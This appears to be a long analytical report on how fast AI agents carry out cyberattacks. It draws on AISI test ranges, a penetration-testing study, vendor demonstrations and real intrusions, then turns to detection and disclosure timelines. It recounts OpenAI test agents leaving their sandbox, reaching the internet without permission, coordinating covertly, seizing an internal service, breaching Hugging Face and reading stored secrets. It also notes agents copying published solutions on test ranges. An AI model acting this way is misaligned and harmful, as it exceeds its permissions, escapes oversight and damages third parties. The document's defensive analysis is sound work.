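AISI also found that the computing an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as much computing. If running time grows in proportion to computing, an exponent of 0.7 would double the agent's speed advantage with each tenfold increase in task length, while an exponent of 1 would leave it unchanged. The lower exponent would make agents especially useful for intrusions that take people weeks. But individual tasks vary a lot around the trend, and the longest hacking task in AISI's set takes an expert only 12 hours.

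### Task length and running time

AISI summarises many of its results as a time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes, which means that the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, though the model itself might take two minutes or an hour.

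In November 2025, AISI estimated that time horizons were doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months. Agents could therefore handle longer jobs without help, but a doubled time horizon doesn't mean that an agent finishes the same job in half the time. Raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increases the best models' estimated horizon from about two hours to 14, though the 14-hour figure is an extrapolation because no task in the set is that long.

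In one AISI test, GPT-5.5 took 10 minutes and 22 seconds to solve a reverse-engineering task, which involves working out how a program functions without its source code. Digital Today reports that AISI thought an expert could spend about 12 hours on it. By that estimate, the model was about 69 times as fast as an expert, compared with 3.8 times for Zero Energy.

Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. Reverse engineering is largely reading and reasoning, which a model does very quickly. An agent crossing a network also has to wait for scans to finish and servers to respond, which takes about as long for an agent as for a person. Applying the factor of 69 to a whole intrusion would therefore be a mistake.

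The human times are uncertain too, which limits speed comparisons even when a range gives the agent and the person the same task. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its shorter tasks and relied on estimates for the rest, and it has only a few timings for the six longest. The 20-hour figure for The Last Ones is also an estimate.

### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a university network

Lin, Jones and colleagues tested people and AI agents on the same networks in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, published in December 2025. They recruited ten professional penetration testers to look for weaknesses in a large university's live computer science networks, which had about 8,000 machines. The researchers gave the same job to six existing agent systems and to ARTEMIS, an orchestration framework they had built.

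The researchers asked each professional for at least ten hours of work over four days of access. Two versions of ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours each, and the researchers counted only the findings from the first ten. The study therefore compares how much people and agents found in about ten hours, not how long each took to reach the same goal.

| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | False alarms | Cost per hour |
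|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS with a mix of models | 11 | 9 | 2 | $59 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 6 | 5 | $18 |
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 2 | $60 each, at typical rates |

The mixed-model version came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals, on a score that rewarded severe and technically difficult findings. Two of the professionals had more valid findings, with 13 each. The mixed-model version cost almost as much per hour as a professional. The low cost that the researchers highlight, $18 an hour, was for the GPT-5 version, which beat only five of the ten professionals.

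About 18% of that version's submissions were false alarms, compared with 3% of the professionals'. In one case, ARTEMIS mistook failed sign-ins for successful ones, an error the researchers consider easy for a person to avoid. An attacker would have to spend time checking such claims, as GTG-1002's operators did.

ARTEMIS wasn't especially fast either. It usually went longer between submissions than the professionals did, even though it ran almost three agents at once on average, and at times eight. But it could work for ten hours without a break, while a professional could spread the same ten hours over four days, so ARTEMIS could do the same amount of work in little more than a tenth of the calendar time. Some of the other agent systems stopped much sooner, one in under 20 minutes, but mostly because they had run out of things to try. Their findings were generally superficial.

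When a scan turned up something interesting, ARTEMIS immediately assigned another agent to it, whereas one professional noted a vulnerable server and never went back. But the best professionals used a weakness to get deeper into the network, while ARTEMIS tended to report it and move on. This is a bigger handicap in an intrusion, where each step depends on the last. ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces and missed a serious flaw that eight of the ten professionals found by using one.

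The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. The study also had too few participants for firm statistical conclusions, and its models date from 2025. Newer agents might do considerably better, given the progress on The Last Ones since then.

Later tests support that expectation only in part. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) report that their agent captured all five targets in one commercial training lab in 77 minutes. In another lab, a network of 15 machines, it captured only 52% of the targets. The researchers also observed agents retrieving published solutions, so a fast time on a public range doesn't always reflect skill.

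AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a two-week exercise in which staff used models to look for configuration mistakes in the institute's own cloud platform. Two weeks is the length of the staff's project, so it can't be compared with the ten hours that ARTEMIS had.

### Company demonstrations

Security companies have published much shorter times. In July 2026, Cato Networks, which sells network security, announced that an agent had gone from outside a simulated company network to full control of it in 40 minutes. *The Agentic Attacker* (Mittelman, Soprin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person gave the agent one instruction and left most of the planning and execution to it. The agent used GPT-5.5, which was publicly available.

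Before that instruction, Cato's researchers had built the laboratory network, connected the model to attack tools, and supplied background information and structured guidance on how to proceed. They tried six scenarios, and some runs failed. Mittelman and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to better guidance, context, tools and co-ordination, with little change to the model.

The 40 minutes is for the fastest successful run after these improvements and excludes the time the researchers spent making them. Members of Scattered Spider achieved something comparable in three hours, copying the password database of an entire Windows network, but they did it at a real company, on a network they had not built.

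Unit 42 reported an even shorter time in 2025, when it used AI to take a simulated ransomware attack from first access to exfiltration in 25 minutes. The average in the real intrusions it investigated in 2024 was two days, about 115 times as long. That comparison greatly exaggerates what AI contributed, because Unit 42 prepared its agents and its target, while the two-day average includes time that real criminals lost to nights, pauses and mistakes.

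Both demonstrations show that a well-prepared agent can complete the stages in sequence without long pauses. They are weaker evidence than AISI's tests because the companies chose the conditions, sell defences against such attacks, and publicised their best times. Neither company timed a person on the same simulated network with the same preparation.

| Test | Clock starts | Clock stops | Time | Measured by | Human-run time for comparison |
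|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero Energy, quickest run | Start of the run, with a head start | Range solved | 5 hours 18 minutes | AISI, via Thesis9 | 20 hours for an easier range, by estimate |
| Reverse-engineering task | Start of the task | Task solved | 10 minutes 22 seconds | AISI, via Digital Today | About 12 hours |
| University network | Start of the test | Fixed limit | 10 hours | Lin and colleagues | About 10 hours of work within four days |
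| Cato's laboratory, quickest run | Single instruction to the agent | Full control of the network | 40 minutes | Mittelman and colleagues | None given |
| Simulated ransomware attack | First access | Exfiltration | 25 minutes | Unit 42 | Two days, the average of real intrusions |

### What the ranges leave out

The Last Ones has no security staff, no software that detects or blocks intruders, and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Its designers also planted a route for the agent to find. Zero Energy has better protection and no planted route, but nobody was monitoring it either.

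The lack of a penalty favours agents that try many things quickly. If each failed attempt on a real network had a 1% chance of alerting someone, 100 failures would have a 63% chance of raising at least one alarm. An agent on a range can ignore this risk, but a careful intruder would make fewer attempts and wait longer between them.

Ranges are also tidier than real organisations, where old machines fail without explanation, documentation is out of date, and an employee may change a password halfway through an attack. ARTEMIS encountered some of these problems on the university network. The Last Ones leaves out the search for a foothold, which can take longer than the rest of an attack. OpenAI's agents spent about 62 hours looking for a way into Hugging Face, longer than they spent on everything after that.

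AISI and CAISI also made the tests easier for the American models by switching off their safeguards, in order to measure everything the models could do. A criminal using the public versions may have to deal with refusals, as the attacker in Mexico did. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, but it completed The Last Ones in only one of ten runs.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested an attacking agent in several ranges against defending agents that could strengthen machines, watch for intruders and respond during the attack. On two simulated networks, one with six machines and one with 30, the best defensive arrangement cut the attacker's success within the 60-minute limit from 100% to zero. On a more complex company network, the attacker took about three times as long to make progress and compromised 45% fewer machines. Most of the researchers work for a security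 company and several others for the firm that supplied some of the ranges, so they have a commercial interest in such tests.

Speed alone did not decide the outcome. The least successful defender on that company network, a smaller model, detected the intruder ten times faster than the leading model did, but then failed to replace the stolen credentials and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

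## Which steps became faster and where people still set the pace

Investigators have timed at least a dozen attacks that used AI agents, but they rarely timed the same part of an attack. The table lists the main cases and one controlled test.

| Case | Interval timed | Elapsed time | Human role | Human-run time and its basis | Evidence on speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-2002, 17 extortion victims | Whole campaign | 1 or 3 months, depending on the source | Directed the agent throughout | None given | Weak, with no time for any single victim |
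| Mexican government | First intrusion to last | About 7 weeks | Sent 1,088 prompts | None given | Good, from a log of commands, though some victims deny a breach |
| GTG-1002, espionage | Two steps of an intrusion | 3 to 10 hours, plus 7 to 30 minutes of review, without waits for a reviewer | Chose targets, approved main steps | None given | Fair, from the AI developer's unpublished records |
| Stolen cloud key | Theft of the key to administrator rights | 8 to 11 minutes | Unclear | None given | Good on time, weak on whether an agent chose the steps |
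| Exposed notebook | First connection to last database command | 69 minutes | May have run the first part | None given | Good, with times to the second |
| Mass credential theft | After a first break-in to thousands of credentials | Under 6 hours | Set the purpose, supplied the prompt | None given | Fair, with details from press reports |
| Cloud extortion | First access to broad compromise | About 72 hours | Unclear | "Weeks" for one person, estimated | Weak, with no exact end point |
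| Ten-hour extortion | Probably break-in to use of the victim's AI services | Under 10 hours | Set goals, made the main decisions | About 2 weeks for red teams, estimated | Fair, with no times for stages |
| Hugging Face | First command to control of several clusters | 6.6 hours, or up to 13 | None during the attack | None given | Good, from both companies' records |
| Taiwanese government | First wave of attacks to last | About 4 days | Set the objective, the rest disputed | "Months" for a team, estimated | Fair, from the agents' own files |
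| Suspected ShinyHunters affiliate | Stolen credential to full control of a cloud account | About 3 hours | Set general goals | None given | Fair, from the AI developer's records |
| Attack with 800 commands | Agent's activity after the foothold | 140 minutes, spread over 2 days | Broke in, set the objective | 23.9 seconds between commands, measured | Good on pace, weak on the whole attack |
| Zero Energy, quickest of 12 runs | Start of the run to solution | 5 hours 18 minutes | None | 20 hours for an easier simulation, estimated | Good, but nobody defended the network |

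Only one row has a measured human pace, and it covers the gap between single commands. Estimates of human pace can vary even for a simulation with a fixed start and end. *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* (Bowley, 2026) gives the expert time for AISI's easier simulation as 14 hours, not 20. With that figure, the quickest Zero Energy run would be 2.6 times as fast as the expert instead of 3.8.

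### Where agents save time

The cases most consistently show faster work where the task is reading text and writing code. In network mapping, for example, scanners could list machines quickly before AI agents existed, but someone then had to read the lists and work out which machines mattered. Dragos found that in Monterrey, Claude picked out the industrial gateway within hours for an attacker who knew little about such equipment. Elsewhere in the Mexican campaign, OpenAI's model produced plans that listed which internal systems to attack next and which credentials to use, according to Security Boulevard's *Hacker Uses Claude, ChatGPT AI Chatbots to Breach Mexican Government Systems*. With these plans, the attacker could start on the next system without first studying it.

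Attackers test credentials with both agents and ordinary code. Help Net Security describes Zerofot, an operation whose operator used coding agents to build a scanner that looked for exposed files on the internet and tried the credentials in them. Between 5 April and 23 May 2026 it collected 2,975 working keys and credentials from 1,742 hosts, about 60 a day. The agents saved time in writing the scanner but didn't make it run faster. Agents probably save more time inside a network, where someone has to work out which system a password opens before trying it. GTG-1002's agents worked this out without guidance.

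Sorting a victim's data is slow for people because they have to understand an unfamiliar business. The suspected ransomware operator who attacked six organisations in June 2026 asked Claude which of one victim's databases mattered most. Claude ranked them and pointed to the live production database and the store of client documents. The operator already had access to the systems, and Claude helped identify what was worth taking. A good ranking can also shorten exfiltration, since the attacker has less to copy.

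The evidence of faster work is strongest for writing attack tools. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Of these, 574 (69%) had used Claude to develop attack tools or similar capabilities, while only 54 (6.5%) had used it for lateral movement. These counts show where attackers want help, but not how much time they save. The best evidence of time saved is the Mexican attacker's log, which SOCRadar reports shows the agent editing a script eight times in seven minutes. Few programmers could diagnose and fix eight errors in a row, each in under a minute.

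Agents also seem to have sped up larger projects. The dozen agents that Sophos found on a customer's network produced nearly 80 pieces of malware and more than 70 ways to evade security software. Sophos and Dragos both estimate that agents did in hours or days what would take a person days or weeks. Neither company timed a programmer for comparison, but they reached similar conclusions from different attackers' files.

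Privilege escalation and lateral movement are harder to judge. In the table, the time taken to gain full control ranges from eight minutes to 13 hours. This spread probably has more to do with the rights that came with the first credential than with the quality of the agents.

Attackers may be starting to use models more in these later stages. Guru and colleagues compared the two halves of the year they studied and found 12% less tool development and 8.9% more searching for user accounts, which usually happens after a break-in. They scored each account in their study for risk, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% to 56%, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed.

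### Where the gain is small or unknown

Most of the short times are measured from when the attacker already has access. That is true of AISI's simulations, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* points out, and of the campaigns in Unit 42's survey. Most of the intrusions by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates started with compromised credentials, according to Anthropic's September report. One affiliate used ten rented machines to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for credentials. The time spent on that search, even if it took weeks, is not included in the three hours that a member of the same collective needed to take over a cloud account.

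Agents were much less successful when they had to find their own way in. GTG-1002's agents failed against most of their targets. GTG-50020, the criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies, tried more than a dozen routes to an unreleased Claude model, and all failed.

The Hugging Face agents did succeed, after a search of two days or more. Hugging Face, as quoted by skybrian, says the agents spent roughly two and a half days inside its infrastructure. That fits a count that starts when they first read internal files, about 11 and a half hours before they could run a command. Counted from when they could run a command, the search took about 50 hours instead of 62, still far longer than the spread to several clusters.

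Agents can shorten the search for a software flaw. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist used Claude to develop and debug an undocumented way into websites in a single session, and got into at least four sites. Anthropic does not say how well protected the sites were. A new flaw also helps only against organisations that run the affected software, so it is hard to infer from this case how much time an agent would save against a specific, well-defended target.

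The evidence is even thinner for industrial systems, the computers that control pumps, turbines and other machinery. The agent in Monterrey never got past the gateway, so there is no completed attack to time.

Simulations suggest that this could change. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* includes Cooling Tower, a simulated seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In later AISI tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The closest real case in Anthropic's September report involves an energy company. Its attackers said they could remotely control the charging current of electric-car chargers in customers' homes, but they were extorting the company and had good reason to exaggerate.

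### What people still decide

Anthropic writes that in the operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, people still set the targets and reviewed the data to be taken. Typing in a target takes seconds, but an intelligence service may discuss the choice for weeks beforehand, and no public case includes that time. Choosing targets can also limit a campaign. In GTG-10007, the agents used by the two students and their colleagues surveyed foreign governments in several regions and produced more leads than the operators followed up. The operators concentrated their own hands-on work on victims in China.

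Approval points delay an intrusion because the agent must wait for an operator to become available and then for the operator's review. GTG-1002's operators took only minutes for the review, but an agent that finishes after they have gone home may wait until morning. The length of that wait depends on the operator's working hours, not on the model.

False findings also take up operators' time, though attackers have begun to automate some of the checking. GTG-50020 had software retest whether the agents' findings gave working access before adding them to a report. GTG-10007's agents tested their attack code on laboratory copies of the target product. Such tests can't determine the value of a stolen document, so people still have to assess that.

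In an extortion, the victim sets part of the pace because its managers have to decide whether to pay. The attacker can only add pressure, as one ShinyHunters affiliate did by placing stolen data on a public website. Suppose an intrusion takes ten hours and the victim uses all of a 72-hour deadline like GTG-2002's. An agent that worked twice as fast would cut the total by about 6%, from 82 hours to 77.

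Spies face a similar delay when they put stolen material to use. GTG-20006, which Anthropic links to Russia, spent its days with the stolen drone software learning the product's design, its suppliers and details of an unannounced product. Agents can help with this analysis. GTG-10007 used 13 of them to collect public military and government material on a schedule, and another program summarised and scored it. But a government then has to decide what to do with the information, and a drone manufacturer would have to redesign something before it could benefit from a rival's plans.

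### Delays that have nothing to do with the operator

An attacker who wants to stay hidden may have to keep the agents slow. Anthropic writes that the sustained nature of GTG-1002's activity eventually triggered its detection. Cruz and colleagues advise defenders to look for bursts of requests and many sign-ins at once, which are side effects of working fast. One agent ran 800 commands in 140 minutes. If an attacker limited it to one command every ten minutes to blend in with normal traffic, the same commands would take about five and a half days, and a faster model would not shorten that time.

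AI developers can stop a campaign by banning the accounts behind it, as Anthropic did with GTG-1002 within weeks of the first confirmed attack. Some attackers have reduced this risk by using stolen AI keys. One criminal group ran further attacks for about three weeks on a key stolen from a victim, and the French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen keys. If attackers run a freely available model on their own machines, there is no account for a developer to ban. Models can also refuse in the middle of an attack. In one of the June ransomware intrusions, Claude stopped when it recognised a live system whose owner had not clearly authorised the work, and the operator had to start a new session.

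Network segmentation divides a network into zones and strictly limits traffic between them. It can delay an agent no matter how many attempts the agent makes, as it did at Hugging Face's main databases.

Agents also have to wait for other computers. Brucato and Clark report that the attacker who gained administrator rights in eight minutes went on to try five times to rent one type of machine, and failed each time because Amazon had no capacity. Large downloads take time whether a person or an agent starts them. ShinyHunters affiliates took more than a terabyte from one technology company, and copying a terabyte over a 100-megabit-per-second connection takes about 22 hours.

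The model's running time also adds delay, and harder attacks take longer to run. AISI found that an agent's progress through its simulations rises with the logarithm of the computing it uses, so going from 1 million to 10 million tokens yields roughly the same progress as going from 10 million to 100 million. If the agent works through those tokens one after another, the second gain takes ten times as long.

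### What the slow part does to the total

Engineers have a formula for this problem, known as Amdahl's law, which they use to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole computer. If a share *f* of the original time goes on work that now runs *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before, then

overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Suppose a hypothetical intrusion takes 14 days when people run it. They spend 12 of those days mapping, testing credentials, writing tools and sorting data, and the other two making decisions and waiting. If agents do the first group of tasks 30 times faster, the 12 days shrink to 0.4. The other two days stay the same, so the intrusion takes 2.4 days. In the formula, *f* is 12/14 and *s* is 30, which gives an overall speed-up of 5.8.

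Faster agents would save little more time. If they worked 60 times faster instead of 30, the total would fall only from 2.4 days to 2.2. Even infinitely fast agents could not bring it below two days, so the speed-up cannot exceed a factor of 7. Agents can also lengthen the slow part by producing false findings that need checking. If that added a day, the total would rise from 2.4 days to 3.4 and the speed-up would drop to a factor of 4.1.

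The same reasoning can be used to check published claims. If Unit 42's attacker really took ten hours to do what would take red teams 80 working hours, then every decision and wait had to fit into those ten hours, and at least seven-eighths of the work must have been the kind that agents can speed up. That is plausible for an intrusion with one attentive operator and no negotiation included in the ten hours, but much less plausible for an operation that needed a superior's permission at each stage.

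The formula describes a single intrusion whose fast and slow parts happen one after another. An operator with several targets leaves the agents idle for less time, but each intrusion still includes its own wait.

### Removing the approval points

Suppose that waiting for approval takes up one and a half of the two slow days in the invented intrusion, mostly because the operator is asleep or busy, and waiting for computers takes up the other half-day. Removing the approval points would cut the total from 2.4 days to 0.9 and raise the speed-up from 5.8 times to almost 16 times. The attacker would gain far less by doubling the speed of the agents.

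But attackers can get most of that gain without giving up control. If someone is always on hand and the reviews take an hour in total, the intrusion lasts about 0.94 days, roughly an hour longer than with no approvals. A criminal group could do this by working in shifts. An attacker working alone has a stronger reason to let the agents run unattended, at least overnight.

Attackers have reason to keep some approval points because agents make damaging mistakes. At an Australian energy utility, one of the six organisations attacked in June 2026, Claude tried to change a firewall's settings and the firewall became unreachable. An outage like that can alert the victim and cut off the attacker's access. A human reviewer might have stopped the change, but only if they understood firewalls better than the agent did.

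An attacker can let an agent take some steps on its own and require human approval for others. Reading a file or listing machines is easy to abandon if it turns out to be useless, but changing a firewall or copying out a database can't be undone. GTG-1002 divided the work between agents and people roughly according to this difference. As agents become more reliable, attackers will probably remove the approvals that mainly catch errors and keep those that involve political risk or money.

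### Why the published cases look fast

Fast intrusions are more likely to become public, because an attack that takes ten hours is news, while one in which an agent helped someone for three weeks looks much like any other breach. This can make the average intrusion seem much faster than it is. If 100 intrusions lasted 1 hour, 2 hours and so on up to 100 hours, their average would be 50.5 hours, but readers would see an average of 5.5 hours if investigators published only the ten fastest.

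Anthropic says in its September report that the cases it chose "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied are a broader sample, and only about one in 15 of them used Claude for lateral movement. But the researchers included only accounts whose activity they knew enough about to classify, so an attacker who asked a few vague questions and left would probably not be among them.

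AI developers also see only activity on their own models. Anthropic acknowledged this in its report on GTG-1002, although it thought the case probably reflected how attackers use other advanced models too. The attacker in the Mexican case used two companies' models for different jobs, so neither company's records alone could show the whole campaign. Attackers who switch to models they run themselves, who may be those with the most to hide, do not appear in this evidence at all.

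Many of the remaining timings come from companies that sell defences. Brucato and Clark's account of the eight-minute intrusion, for example, lists the rules in their employer's product that can detect such an attack. The elapsed times are more reliable than the claimed speed-ups because they usually come from logs that a victim or another investigator could check. The speed-ups also depend on estimates of the "weeks" or "months" that people would have needed, and a company can choose a high figure without contradicting any record.

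Some of the selection may work in the other direction. Gambit and Dream learned of the Mexican and Taiwanese campaigns from files investigators could find online. More careful attackers may be quicker because they are more skilled, or slower because they try to hide, and the public cases don't show which.

An experiment avoids much of this bias because the researchers choose the participants before anyone knows the result. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial of what access to AI added, in which 157 people without expert skills attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Such a trial includes the people whom AI did not help, whereas there is little reason for a threat report to mention someone who gave up.

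## How long detection, attribution and disclosure took

Anthropic detected the group GTG-1002 in mid-September 2025, spent the next ten days mapping its campaign and made the campaign public on 13 November. Anthropic has not explained the seven-week gap between the end of the mapping and the announcement. The two steps that Anthropic timed in the group's intrusions took three to ten hours of work by AI agents. Few other cases have firm dates for the defenders' actions.

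| Case | Attack | Detection | Attacker identified | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Began up to two weeks before detection | Mid-September 2025 | Date not given | 13 November 2025, about 8 weeks after detection |
| Mexican government | Late December 2025 to mid-February 2026 | Date not given | Not named | February 2026, within about 2 weeks of the end |
| Mass credential theft (Google) | Under 6 hours, between April and June 2026 | Date not given | Not named | 8 September 2026, 10 to 23 weeks later |
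| Taiwanese government | 1 to 4 July 2026 | July, with alerts from the 20th | Not made public | 12 August 2026, 39 days after the end |
| Hugging Face | 9 to 13 July 2026 | By 13 July | 20 July | 16 July (the attack), 21 July (its source) |

Victims may learn of a campaign before it is announced, but other possible targets usually have to wait for the announcement unless they have an information-sharing agreement with the company that discovered it. Google described its case in one edition of a recurring report, so the publishing schedule may explain some of the delay in announcing it.

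### Three alerts at OpenAI

The Hugging Face case has the most complete dates because both companies published theirs. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that some signals could have prompted an earlier response. Around 26 May, more than six weeks before the break-in, an internal team saw an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scan to the hacking test and found the message board, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue.

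Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded the internal service that supplied their software packages. An alert followed on 5 July, and responders found that agents had taken administrator control of the service. The responders shut it down that day, had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July and let the tests resume on 7 July. Agents were back on the public internet at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, about three hours after the first agents in the new runs started.

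The responders treated the incident as a compromised service, which they knew how to repair. The leaders of incident response did not yet understand why it mattered that agents in separate tests were working together. OpenAI now says such behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and it is setting rules for who must respond.

The third alert came at 12:03 on 19 July, almost six days after the last recorded action at Hugging Face. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders began stopping the tests at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime, the agents had read 956 stored secrets and taken control of a machine outside their test environment. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the model family behind the attack by 23 July, but it then found one more version running and stopped it on 29 July.

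OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes when its monitors flag concerning behaviour. If staff cannot rule out a false alarm within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. If OpenAI had met both limits on 19 July, it would have paused the tests by 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the agents read the secrets. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which examines agents' written reasoning as well as their actions, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. It made that judgement in hindsight, and staff would still have had to take the alert more seriously than they took the one on 27 June.

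OpenAI's response has received little outside scrutiny. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Wijk and colleagues agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how effective its safeguards were or how well it handled the incident. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told the site that what OpenAI knew and when remained an open question.

### A weekend of unconnected signals

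Hugging Face cut the agents off within about 46 hours of their first command on one of its machines, compared with a median dwell time of 14 days in the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2025. Noze reports that several of the company's security tools produced signals during the attack, but that the company neither raised their priority nor combined them in time. If it had, it might have cut the agents off sooner.

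In its first disclosure, Hugging Face credited an AI system that sorts security alerts with connecting the signals and exposing the intrusion. Tech Trenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack* suggests that the system connected the signals but did not alert the on-call team, which would fit both accounts. The agents ran their first command on a Saturday and were cut off on a Monday. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

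Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem of the incident, writes on the SANS website that the agents' reconnaissance appeared as many weak signals, each too minor to escalate. He recommends planting fake credentials and systems. Employees have no reason to use them, so a single attempt can justify an alarm.

### Seventeen thousand events to read

Hugging Face then had to work out what the agents had done. It gave the log of 17,613 recovered actions to its own AI agents, which reconstructed the order of events, listed the credentials involved and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days. Nobody timed analysts on the same log, but the comparison is plausible. At one minute per action, reading the log would take one person 294 hours, or a team of ten almost four eight-hour days.

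Much of the evidence was also hard to interpret. The agents had encoded their traffic, and noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only a quarter of the secrets found by fully decoding them. Lee adds that the agents left behind test code that looked just like malicious software. Hugging Face rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure from clean copies because it could not tell the two apart.

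The choice of model caused another delay. Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. Noze identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own servers. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) reports that this decision received more attention than the intrusion.

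Hugging Face has not said how many hours it lost to the refusals. It doesn't regard them as an argument against safeguards. Using its own servers also kept the stolen credentials in-house. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* advises security teams to test their analysis models on real attack material before they need them. OpenAI (2026) has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives vetted defenders access to its models for security work.

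Even with AI to help, Hugging Face took two weeks after cutting off the agents to publish its detailed timeline, on 27 July. Three days earlier, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) had noted that neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face had disclosed the exact date of the attack. Without a published timeline, it was easy to misjudge the agents' speed. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites Hugging Face's first post for the claim that the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions "in a matter of hours", but the actions took four and a half days. The post gave a time in hours only for the company's own analysis.

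### A week without a culprit

Identifying the source took longer than stopping the intrusion or first analysing it. On 16 July, Hugging Face could say only that the attacker's software resembled a framework for security research. It reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing which model the agents used. From 13 to 20 July, Hugging Face did not know whether the attacker was a criminal, a foreign state or a company running a test. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack only to an "AI agent framework" on 20 July.

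OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about its own data. Willison, working from OpenAI's conference talk, gives the date as 16 July. After the third alert, OpenAI's responders searched files that the agents had stored in another organisation's online account. They found Hugging Face credentials there and contacted the company on 20 July to have them revoked. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Its investigators had also found the same online account and the name of one of OpenAI's servers.

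Hugging Face has not said when it noticed the server name. The name might not have identified the attacker anyway, because a server that appears in an attack may belong to another victim. The agents had worked through public websites and other people's accounts, so many of the traces led to bystanders. The two companies realised they were dealing with the same incident only when they compared their evidence.

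Luck also played a part. According to OpenAI, the activity behind the 19 July alert had not contributed to the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's own systems, the company might have taken much longer to search its files for Hugging Face's credentials. A criminal or a spy would have had no reason to call the victim. It is hard to say how long attribution takes in such cases, because Taiwan's government has not named the source it identified and Anthropic has not said when it traced GTG-1002 to the Chinese state.

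Schneier wrote that if the model had come from a Chinese company, "This would be an international crisis." Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety, told KQED that if a foreign state carried out such an intrusion deliberately, people would probably call it espionage, and it would eventually lead to an indictment or sanctions. Both scenarios assume that the culprit is known. A government under pressure to respond during a week like the one in July might accuse the wrong country or mistake an accident for an attack.

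Legal responsibility also remained unsettled after OpenAI was named. *When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), an analysis by the international law firm HSF Kramer, explains that British computer-misuse offences depend on what a person knew and intended. No court has decided how those requirements apply to someone whose agent attacks a third party without being asked to. Mission Local reports that California's attorney general has announced an investigation into the incident.

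### Reporting deadlines and the length of an attack

Several laws set deadlines for reporting incidents of this general kind.

| Law | Who must report | Clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law (GDPR) | An organisation responsible for personal data affected by a breach | Awareness of the breach | 72 hours, where feasible |
| EU cybersecurity law (NIS2) | Organisations it covers, after a significant incident | Awareness of the incident | 24 hours for a warning, 72 hours for a notification, one month for a final report |
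| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, after a serious incident | Not specified | "Without undue delay" |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, after a critical safety incident | Discovery | 15 days |

HSF Kramer, which describes the three European rules, writes that the first two apply in the same way whether or not the attacker is human. It does not say that either applied to Hugging Face, an American company that was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. The European Commission could not enforce the AI Act's rules for these developers until 2 August, after the incident.

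The Californian deadline did not apply. A state official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. The law firm O'Melveny says that loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls can also count, but Mission Local notes that the law covers this only outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were taking a test. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company now wants a stronger law.

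If these deadlines had applied, both companies would probably have met them. If Hugging Face became aware of the intrusion on Monday 13 July, its 72 hours ended on Thursday 16 July, the day it told the public. OpenAI published the day after it discovered the link, and its 15 days from that discovery would have ended on 4 August. An analysis by the California Assembly counts the 15 days from the incident instead, which would have made the deadline 28 July if the incident ended on 13 July. Counting from the incident would penalise a developer that discovers its part in an attack late.

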